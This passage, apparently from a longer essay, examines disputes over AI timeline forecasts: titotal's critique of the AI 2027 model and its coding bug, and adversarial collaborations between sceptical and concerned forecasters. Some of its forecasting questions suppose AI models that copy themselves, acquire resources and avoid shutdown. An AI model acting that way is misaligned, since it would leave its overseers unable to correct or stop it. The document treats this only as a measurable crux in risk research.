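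The AI 2027 team now relies on two other arguments. One builds on a statement by METR's own researchers that an AGI able to do everything human experts can would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI ever exists, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Titotal found an infinite horizon hard to believe, since it would cover tasks that take a person a thousand years.

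Lifland replied with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster. Suppose an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of finishing a very long task. In the same time, a fast one can make 100 attempts, which gives her an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. She passes the 80% threshold however long the task is, if her attempts are independent and she can tell when one has worked.

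This makes an infinite horizon easier to accept, but it applies only to the far end of the curve. Growth could be steady up to a ten-year horizon and speed up afterwards. Lifland thinks the change would come sooner, because long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once. Titotal suspects the opposite for language models, which learn from examples, because people have written far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones.

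Neither had data on this. Lifland tried to test his intuition by estimating how hard various jumps would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By his estimates, the model's constant 10% therefore bends the curve too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He couldn't find a better curve that was equally simple, so he kept the constant rate and lowered its central figure to 8%. The criticism also left him more confident in superexponential growth, the idea titotal most disliked, and he decided that the 45% weight he had given it was too low.

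Lifland had a good answer to the objection about nanosecond horizons, and it removes the absurd result. He ties the doubling time to how capable the AI is, so someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. On the model's curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

But the choice of threshold still has little effect on the date the superexponential curve predicts. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet the curve reaches it less than eight months later. Nobody knows the right threshold, which matters little if the curve is right, but if the curve is wrong, the forecast understates one of its largest uncertainties.

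### Inputs without uncertainty

The AI 2027 timelines model uses a range for most of its inputs, but it fixes the starting horizon at 15 minutes and α at 10% in every run. Titotal objected to both of these choices.

He was right about α. With Lifland's ten-year threshold, raising α from 5% to 15% cuts the time until the superhuman coder from 51 months to 28. Lifland gave α a range in his next version but left the starting horizon as it was, because he correctly thought changing it would make little difference. On the superexponential curve, starting from 30 minutes instead of 15 shortens the forecast by less than a month.

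### Fitting the past

Titotal also ran the model backwards (backcasting). The model's equations implied that AI research in 2025 was moving 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic research by only 3–30%. For earlier years, the equations implied that AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI.

The authors later traced this to a mistake in their code. They thought AI was making algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast, and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make it 8.5 times as fast. They needed a curve between the two. If x is the share of the journey completed, the code used this multiplier:

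1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ˣ

Lifland had meant to apply the growth only to the part above 1, which is AI's contribution:

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)ˣ

The published and intended versions both start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but halfway between, the published version gives 3.06 and the intended one gives 1.87. Running the model backwards in time makes x negative, which takes the published version below 1, while the intended one always stays above 1. Correcting this alone moved the model's median nine months later. Titotal had attributed the problem to the equation rather than a coding mistake, but his test led the forecasters to the mistake.

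With the correction, the superexponential curve also fits METR's past measurements much better, while the steady one fits them worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was partly luck, because nobody had checked it before publication.

They still disagree about how much a poor fit to past data should count against a model. Titotal expects a model to match existing data before anyone relies on it. Lifland thinks backcasts are useful but gives little weight to the oldest points, which come from a different set of very short tasks. Zvi, who wrote a long reply to the critique, thought the superexponential growth would mostly happen later, so the curves didn't need to match past data.

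Zvi may be right that AI's help with research has only begun to matter. But if a forecaster explains every mismatch between model and data this way, no existing data can contradict the model. Here the mismatch exposed a real error, which is a good reason to check a model against existing data even if one expects the trend to change.

A close fit to past data is also weak evidence that a curve will predict well. Titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points, and both matched closely. By 2030, one had become infinite, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. He then drew six possible futures, without endorsing any, and noted when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

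| Assumption about time horizons | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast 2024–25 rate continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

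Kokotajlo and Lifland liked this part and said it would have fit on their own blog. A reader of the critique called it the core of the dispute, arguing that people choose between such curves based on what they already believe about AI.

Newer data has helped a little in choosing between exponential and superexponential growth. In January 2026, titotal wrote that METR's exponential had held up for almost a year and the superexponential prediction had not. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. An exponential that starts at 15 minutes in April 2025 and doubles every seven months reaches just under an hour by that date. Lifland's central settings for superexponential growth give about eight hours with the coding mistake and about three and a half hours without it.

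That result fits the corrected curve well, but steady doubling every three and a half to four months gives roughly two and a half to three and a half hours. The measurement is therefore evidence against slow growth and against the model as published, but it is only one noisy data point and can't show whether doublings are getting shorter.

### Where the text and the code differed

Some of titotal's complaints were that the write-up would mislead readers about what the authors had done. The second method, which the authors preferred, began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. But the simulation used date ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic entered themselves instead of the fitted dates. The fit gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland entered September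 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026.

Lifland said the fit had informed these judgements and defended using intuition to adjust a statistical result, but he accepted that the text should have been clearer. Titotal also had to correct himself, because he had called the omission of these dates a falsehood and then found them in a table he had missed.

The curve depended on the highest possible score on RE-Bench, which nobody knew. The authors assumed it was about 2.0, above the 1.5 they set for the best human. If they had assumed 1.4, the curve would never have reached the human level. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the resulting curve implied that AI scores had almost stopped rising. The authors replied that this made no sense, because METR's reference solutions already scored about twice that ceiling. They were right to reject such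 a low ceiling, but their need to do so shows how little the data contributed to the curve. They dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

The scenario's best-known graph had a similar problem. It showed METR's measurements next to a steeply rising curve that the model hadn't produced. Lifland had run out of time to plot a real run of the model, so he drew a simplified version in which each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the last. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander cited new results that landed near this curve as weak support for their forecast. Months later the authors found that the curve also had a bug.

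They apologized, but said the error had understated their case. The drawn curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so results that matched the curve were ahead of the model. That is correct, but anyone who took the match as evidence that the model worked was comparing the results with the wrong curve.

### What the corrections did to the forecast

Lifland replied in June 2025 that the criticisms weren't strong enough to move his overall median much, but he soon added a note saying that they might be. The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under their scheme to reward people who found errors.

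By December they had calculated that fixing everything the two critics had found in the time-horizon method, along with a few smaller issues, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that the model had important limitations and some errors but wasn't "bad", since 2027 was still a serious possibility. Titotal could reply that a forecast which moves by more than two years when people check it was never reliable enough to persuade anyone. Both can be right, because a 30% chance is plenty to justify preparing for an early arrival, and someone who read the original 55% as a careful estimate was misled.

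### Is a flawed model better than none?

The AI Futures Project argues that the alternative to modelling is relying on "vibes" alone, and that combining them with a model is better. Lifland gives the example of law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career, so someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it is far away.

Titotal recommends plans that work across a wide range of futures. Lifland agrees, but says this advice is hard to follow without some idea of how likely those futures are. If AGI were equally likely in each of the next thousand years, a robust plan would look quite different from one that gives some weight to what AI companies' own staff expect. Lifland also pointed out that titotal never gave his own probability of AGI by 2030. Titotal had declined to offer a rival model because he thought it would be just as shaky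 and would make people overconfident.

Other readers disputed the idea that a poor model is always better than none. One pointed to the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and to an influential paper on government debt that politicians cited in support of spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. He thought people would have been better off without either model.

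Gregory Lewis, the defender of epistemic modesty, suggested as a compromise that someone who wants to use models should collect many different ones, including some in which progress stalls, and give the *AI 2027* model very little weight. Suppose she gives it a fifth of the weight, and her other models average an 8% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Her overall chance is 17% with the model's original estimate of 55%, and 12% with the corrected 30%. Correcting the errors lowers her estimate by 5 percentage points, compared with 25 for someone who relied on *AI 2027* alone.

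Lewis's approach needs other models, and few people had built any. One forecaster commented that he had made his own forecast from METR's data, with a median of 2030 and less than a 10% chance for 2027. He thought that fewer of titotal's criticisms applied to it, but that it still assumed too much certainty about the type of curve. This is a better answer to the authors' challenge than refusing to forecast. It also suggests that a simpler model can support fairly short timelines without the disputed curve.

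The dispute may have made the model seem more important than its authors thought it was. One person who helped with *AI 2027* described it as a rough check that had vaguely informed the story. Kokotajlo said this understated its role, but he had originally chosen 2027 based only partly on a crude early version of the second method. He would have rewritten the scenario only if the finished model had made 2027 look implausible.

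That helps explain why correcting the errors didn't change the authors' minds as much as titotal might have hoped. It also means that readers persuaded by the equations were relying on something that mattered less to the authors than their general judgement. Some readers were surprised to learn that the model hadn't generated the story. The meaning of the scenario's date is also open to argument. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the authors tried to describe what they thought most likely, but that people could debate whether this means the median or the mode.

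### Calling a model "bad"

Zvi praised the substance of the critique but complained about its presentation. He thought the word "bad" in the title was meant to lower the model's status among people who would read only the title. He also thought titotal was judging a forecast about AI by the standards of physics, when the test should have been whether the model was better than guessing.

An AI safety researcher defended the title of titotal's post. He argued that titotal had already discussed the details with the authors in private, and that the post was for the public. Since many of those readers see only titles, he thought the title had to make clear that a prestigious piece of work didn't deserve its reputation.

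A commenter under Zvi's reply accused him of a double standard, saying he hadn't objected when *AI 2027* used gripping storytelling and a large publicity campaign to raise the status of short timelines. Someone who had helped with the scenario answered that it had gone through an unusually thorough review before the publicity began, and that nothing in it was as crude as calling an opponent's work "bad" in a title.

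Another participant distinguished titles that make a specific claim from titles that only give a verdict. He would have preferred something like "AI 2027's Graphs Are Made Up And Unjustified", which is ruder but makes a claim readers can check. Someone else objected that the critique covered far more than graphs, so a short, accurate title would have been hard to write.

The distinction is useful, but the title did little harm here. Lifland thanked titotal within hours, answered the main points and paid him. The authors spent part of their December reply arguing about whether "bad" was fair, which readers didn't need.

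The economist Tyler Cowen concluded instead that people who warn about AI should submit their models to academic journals. Zvi replied that the exchange was itself a good example of peer review. A reader objected that journal reviewers would have examined the model before publication, whereas most people who saw *AI 2027* will never see the critique.

Lifland's account supports that reader. He said the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The authors sent the model to everyone who received the later drafts, but he thought almost nobody looked at it, and nobody raised titotal's objections. The hundreds of people who reviewed the scenario therefore gave little assurance that the model was sound. Journal review might have taken a year or more, by which time the forecast would have been out of date, but paying two or three modellers to check the code before the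 launch would have cost little.

### The later versions

The AI 2027 forecasters have revised or replaced their timelines model several times. The table gives the model's main results alongside the forecasters' own medians, which include their adjustments for things the model leaves out.

| Date | Source of the forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Time-horizon method, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
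| April 2025 | RE-Bench method, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's own view | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland's own view | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| June 2025 | Revised time-horizon method | Superhuman coder | 2029 |
| June 2025 | Revised RE-Bench method | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo's own view | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
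| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's own view | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland's own view | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures authors, if no deliberate slowdown | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

At the end of December 2025 the authors replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Its simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened, and it allows for research getting harder as easy discoveries run out. It put full automation of coding about three years later than the old model did, mostly because the authors now expected AI to help less before that point. The change of milestone from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder doesn't explain the delay, because an Automated Coder seems no harder to build.

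The new model still depends on the disputed curve. A reader of titotal's critique ran the model with doublings that never get easier and got 2042 as the arrival date for the Automated Coder. Titotal wasn't keen to review another version, but after a quick look he said he still wanted to see the authors test their model against real data.

Newspapers presented the rebuilt model as a retreat from the original forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said this and other articles contained substantial errors. Comparing the year in the scenario's title with a later median exaggerates the change, because 2027 was not the authors' median when they published. Kokotajlo's date for automated coding had moved one to two years, from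 2028 to late 2029.

Lifland's median for AGI had moved further, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He attributed the July change to the corrections and to METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down, and the November change to early results from the new model.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier again, by more than a year, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. When the AI Futures Project introduced that update, it reminded readers that it had promised to revise in both directions. By November the forecasters expected an AI that could replace a company's researchers, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027.

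The AI 2027 authors regard such revisions as normal in a young field and point out that errors don't always make timelines too short. Kokotajlo says that a later model by Tom Davidson, who wrote the semi-informative priors report, also had some inputs badly wrong. Correcting them brought its median for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. A sceptic can answer that nobody should trust a date that an error can move by several years in either direction.

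The reason for each change in the forecast matters more than its direction. In 2025, the dates moved later largely because of mistakes and changes in the modelling. Those revisions show that the original model was less reliable than it looked, but they give little evidence about whether AI had slowed. In November 2026, the dates moved earlier after METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is evidence about the input the forecasters had lowered when they rebuilt the model.

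## What happened when opponents worked together

Titotal and the *AI 2027* forecasters mostly argued through long posts in which each side chose which points to answer. Other opponents have worked through the same questions together, sometimes for months and with moderators who kept them on topic. They came to understand each other fairly well, but their forecasts hardly changed.

### Prizes for persuasion

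The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument would bring superforecasters and experts closer to agreement. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts within their own group, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

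Some people blamed the format. One participant said his team's discussions had tailed off over the months. Another had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain to anyone else why it was underrated. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were meeting the arguments for the first time and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

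### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next project partly to test these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, an adversarial collaboration they ran in April and May 2023. Opponents in such a collaboration have to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds.

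The subject was the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

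The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which each summarized the other's view and then suggested possible cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

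The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance of catastrophe and ended with 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%.

Even these small changes had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 than they had expected. Only one cited something like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

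The two groups seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, both named much the same arguments for a low risk: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They also largely agreed on the arguments for a high risk. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out a concerned participant's argument that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. This is a serious omission because that argument reverses the sceptics' first one.

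### Agreement about 2100, disagreement about speed

The table shows the project's median forecasts of when AI will arrive and how quickly it will change the world.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 10% | 25% |
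| Economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of a set of very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The agreement in the first row may be weaker than it looks, because people with medians of 2040 and 2075 could both give a 90% chance by 2100. But the sceptics clearly didn't deny that very capable AI is possible, or even that it will probably come this century.

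The two sides disagreed much more about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but didn't expect it to displace humans for another 350 years. Some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capable AI takes a long time to change the world. The Forecasting Research Institute says it still can't fully explain why the sceptics forecast such a long delay.

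The two groups gave similar chances of serious harm over a thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or well-being. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it out. Much of their disagreement about the danger of AI is therefore about timing, although the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes than existential catastrophe.

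### Measuring how much a crux matters

The organisers wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that people could learn something before the end of the century. They and the participants suggested about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". From these estimates, the organisers calculated each person's implied probability of a catastrophe if the answer was "no".

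They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change her belief. Their measure uses logarithms, because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their published figures match a standard formula based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a forecast is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

value of information = H(before) − expected H(after)

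Entropy is zero when a person is certain and highest at 50%. The logarithms are to base 10.

In one of their examples, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be shown to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. Her entropy is 0.2173 now and will be 0.2575 if the answer is yes or 0.1888 if it is no, so she expects an average of 0.2128 (0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888). The value of information is the difference between her current and expected entropy, about 0.0045.

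Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173 of Alice's uncertainty, and she expects the answer to this question to remove about 2.1% of that. She expects it to move her forecast by 5.6 percentage points on average. The question scored fairly high compared with others in the project.

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also measured a question's "value of discrimination", which is how much its answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. In their ideal case, one person gives a 1% chance of extinction and the other gives 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree almost completely.

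The participants found nothing close to this. The strongest crux resolving by 2030 was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. For the pair of opponents the organisers used to represent the typical disagreement, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by 5.35%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

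The median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, but said it would raise her estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would put the risk at 25% if it happened and about 23% if it didn't. So even after such a finding, the two groups' estimates would still be far apart.

The questions about economic growth explained even less of the disagreement. If growth exceeded 15% in some year before 2070, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 26% and the median sceptic at 0.5%. If it didn't, they would put it at about 20% and 0.1%. So two people could agree on when AI will transform the economy and still disagree almost as much about whether it will destroy humanity.

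Apart from the 2070 growth question, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters raising their estimates, and the concerned group from well-known alignment researchers lowering theirs. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers lowered theirs. Giving more weight to one's own side may be reasonable, since when people we trust change their minds, it is usually because of surprising news. But if both groups wait for their own experts to change their minds first, neither will learn much from the other group's experts.

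The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. The organisers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises together, which might move them much further. The project was also small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so it is weak evidence about people with moderate views.

### Three forecasters and one scenario

In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil spent three hours looking for the source of their disagreement in a written conversation, *AI Timelines*. They started from their probability curves for when 99% of remote jobs would be automated; Ord later compared these curves. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

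The first candidate crux was how far AI companies could get by spending more on chips already for sale. Once they had used up this "compute overhang", they would have to wait for the world to build more chip factories, and progress would slow. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not come before then. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could do the remote jobs by that point.

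Cotra remarked that it is hard to argue over whether a probability is 25% or 50%. To move from 25% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence only three times as likely under her opponent's view as under her own. People can easily believe they have that much evidence, and it's hard for anyone else to show that they don't.

They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law is that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Erdil and Cotra would multiply the expected wait, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. If the expected wait is 20 years, doubling it gives 40 and adding three gives 23. Kokotajlo argued that the law applies to plans with many steps, not to extrapolations of steady trends, since nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays. He had applied Hofstadter's law to his own fastest scenario, doubling a two-year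 wait to four.

The most promising crux was transfer learning, the ability to apply what one has learned in one setting to a very different one. Erdil said he would move substantially towards the others if, in 2025, he saw an AI trained on other kinds of video games play a first-person shooter decently after an hour's practice. Cotra also thought strong transfer would bring her close to Kokotajlo's dates. Kokotajlo didn't consider it a crux, because he thought an AI with poor transfer could still speed up AI research if its makers trained it specifically for that work.

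Finally, Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario ending in superintelligence in 2026, and all three estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if each stage came true. He later said the scenario was about a year faster than his median.

| Stage | What has happened by then | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024 | A better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
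| Third quarter of 2024 | It becomes a popular assistant that works unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025 | A bigger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026 | AI does nearly all the AI research at its parent company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
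| Third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil give very different answers, but up to the third quarter of 2025 they differ mostly in where they start and respond to the evidence in much the same way. Kokotajlo's odds rise by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. If Erdil had started at 50%, the same rise in odds would have taken him to 87%, close to Kokotajlo's 90%.

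Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% at the next stage came from how he read one sentence. He took it to mean that AI was doing all the work of running the company. He said that if AI was only doing the research, he might change his estimate a little or not at all. Kokotajlo had meant only the research, so their search for a crux exposed a real disagreement about whether an AI that automates AI research would soon be able to do everything else.

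### A crux with a factor of three

Erdil and Matthew Barnett recorded a similar conversation, *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, in March 2025, when both worked at Epoch AI. They estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

Barnett argued that AI had mastered game playing, then language, then mathematics and reasoning in about ten years. If only three or four areas remained, AGI might be 10 to 15 years away. Erdil replied that developers had increased computing power about a billionfold over that decade, or about a thousandfold for each area, and could manage perhaps another thousandfold by 2030, enough for one more area. Barnett called this a very good point, but the argument depends on knowing how many areas are left. Erdil thought there were probably more than people noticed, because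 a missing ability becomes obvious only once AI has mastered the others.

They agreed on most of the facts about current models. Both had seen AI that could solve hard mathematics get stuck on web pages or in simple games. Barnett expected developers to fix each failure soon, as they had fixed earlier ones. Erdil expected new failures to keep turning up, because he saw no clear trend of improvement in models' ability to carry out plans and adapt when the plans went wrong. Barnett traced much of this disagreement to how well each of them expected transfer learning to work, which he called "a large crux". Erdil had reached the same crux with two other people 16 months earlier, which suggests that it wasn't specific to this conversation.

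Erdil also said that rapid progress at Pokémon games would change his mind, especially at unfamiliar ones for which the model hadn't read a guide. At the time, Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave early in *Pokémon Red*. A later version of Claude finished the game in May 2026. This is the kind of progress he asked for, but it is weaker evidence than progress at an unfamiliar game, because the internet is full of guides to *Pokémon Red*.

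Erdil had already shortened some of his timelines. In 2023 he thought AI might win gold at the mathematical olympiad in about five years, and that individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year in ten years. By 2025 both looked much closer, and he considered the revenue the more important surprise. His median forecast for automating remote jobs fell from 40 years to 30. Barnett asked why he didn't go further, since someone who keeps revising in the same direction should expect the next revision and make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias.

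### The joint essay

Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Their teams had already criticised each other's work when members of both met in July 2025 at a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

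Carlini then drafted an essay from his conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until they could all sign it. Kapoor and colleagues published it that November. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Their main shared predictions were these:

- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and the world in early 2029 will look basically as it did in 2025.
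- By 2027 or 2028, AI could match or beat human experts on nearly all the benchmarks companies were then using.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight on an ordinary website.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

They also agreed on some policies, such as independent audits of advanced AI and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The predictions are weaker than they look, because people with very different probabilities can agree to them. Several are only claims that something is possible. Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland had medians of 2033, 2030 and 2035 for strong AGI, and according to the essay they "only barely" expected it to arrive after 2028. Both sides could agree to the first prediction, that 2029 will begin without strong AGI, even if the sceptics gave it a 99% chance and the other side gave it 60%. With those probabilities,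 the prediction coming true would favor the sceptics by only 1.65 to 1, while strong AGI arriving before 2029 would favor the other side by 40 to 1.

This agreement may have lasted only about a year. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues gave roughly even odds that TED-AI, a milestone close to strong AGI, would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. With another year added, they would probably no longer sign the first prediction. So the two sides may now have the strong near-term disagreement that they did not find at the workshop.

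In 2025 the two sides disagreed about what success on benchmarks would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor thought high scores would show little about whether AI could do people's jobs, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Their opponents accepted that a gap existed between test scores and usefulness but thought it was smaller, and treated tests of AI research as important evidence.

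Narayanan and Kapoor also said that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They think strong AGI can't emerge from a laboratory alone, because AI has to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. This is an honest concession, but it wouldn't give much warning. The essay mentions joint work, then under way, on measurements that would show earlier which future was coming.

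Cotra gave a 25% chance to a future at least as fast as Kokotajlo's and a 15% chance to one at least as slow as Erdil's, and she could explain both. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that a middle ground is hard to find is therefore less true of forecasts. It may be true of whole worldviews, because people can't easily half-believe that automating AI research will cause an explosion of progress.

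### Why they converged so little

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. The participants in the 2023 project could state each other's arguments after dozens of hours of work, and Erdil and Barnett agreed on most of each other's examples. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to achieve, but nobody has shown that more hours would produce it.

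A better explanation is that decisive evidence arrives late. Probability theory also limits how much a person can expect to change her mind, because her present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If she now says 0.1%, she can't give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. Likewise, someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance can't think it more than 10% likely that next year's news will bring her to 20%. Confident people on both sides should therefore expect most future evidence to leave their estimates roughly unchanged.

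News has moved these forecasters more than conversation did. Cotra shortened her timelines after AI improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. By early 2025 Erdil had moved his median for remote work from about 2063 to about 2055, partly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. In early 2025 Cotra also said she was surprised that AI assistants still couldn't shop or book restaurants for her. She took this as some evidence for longer timelines, whereas Kokotajlo had never expected useful assistants to arrive long before superintelligence. The same news can bring two forecasters closer together only if they agree on which developments should come first.

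Different starting points explain much of the remaining disagreement. Before he studied AI, Erdil would have put growth of 30% a year about 200 years away, while Barnett would have said late this century. Barnett suggested that they might have started from different priors and updated in the same way since. The scenario exercise supports this, because the three forecasters' odds rose by similar factors until its last stages.

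But those starting points came partly from how much each person trusted certain kinds of reasoning. Erdil said in 2023 that he was generally sceptical of arguments for wild conclusions, because people can tell persuasive stories on either side. He gave a 50% chance that models based on computing power captured most of what mattered, and said he would have roughly agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of them. Kokotajlo thought that distrusting a conclusion because it sounds wild was a worse guide than building models and debating them, a disagreement that facts about chips or benchmarks could not directly settle.

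The 2023 project found the same division. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought it was too early to call this a difference in worldview, because if the concerned group trusts long arguments only about AI, it is engaging in special pleading. Another reader suggested that the concerned group had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the past.

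The first reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable. People deserve no extra credit for defending a position that is harder to argue for. The unreliability of long arguments is a good reason to start with a low probability, but it doesn't justify keeping that probability low regardless of new evidence, since some steps in the argument can be tested separately. The institute has proposed checking whether people who trust theoretical arguments about AI also trust them in other debates, and whether they forecast more or less accurately than people who don't.

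## Accusations of bias and self-interest

When an opponent understands the arguments and still disagrees, people ask what she gains from her forecast. A company head who predicts AGI in two years can use the forecast to raise money, and a professor who predicts it in fifty can keep his reputation for sober judgment. Almost everyone who forecasts AI has some such motive, so pointing one out helps readers only if they learn from it which errors to look for.

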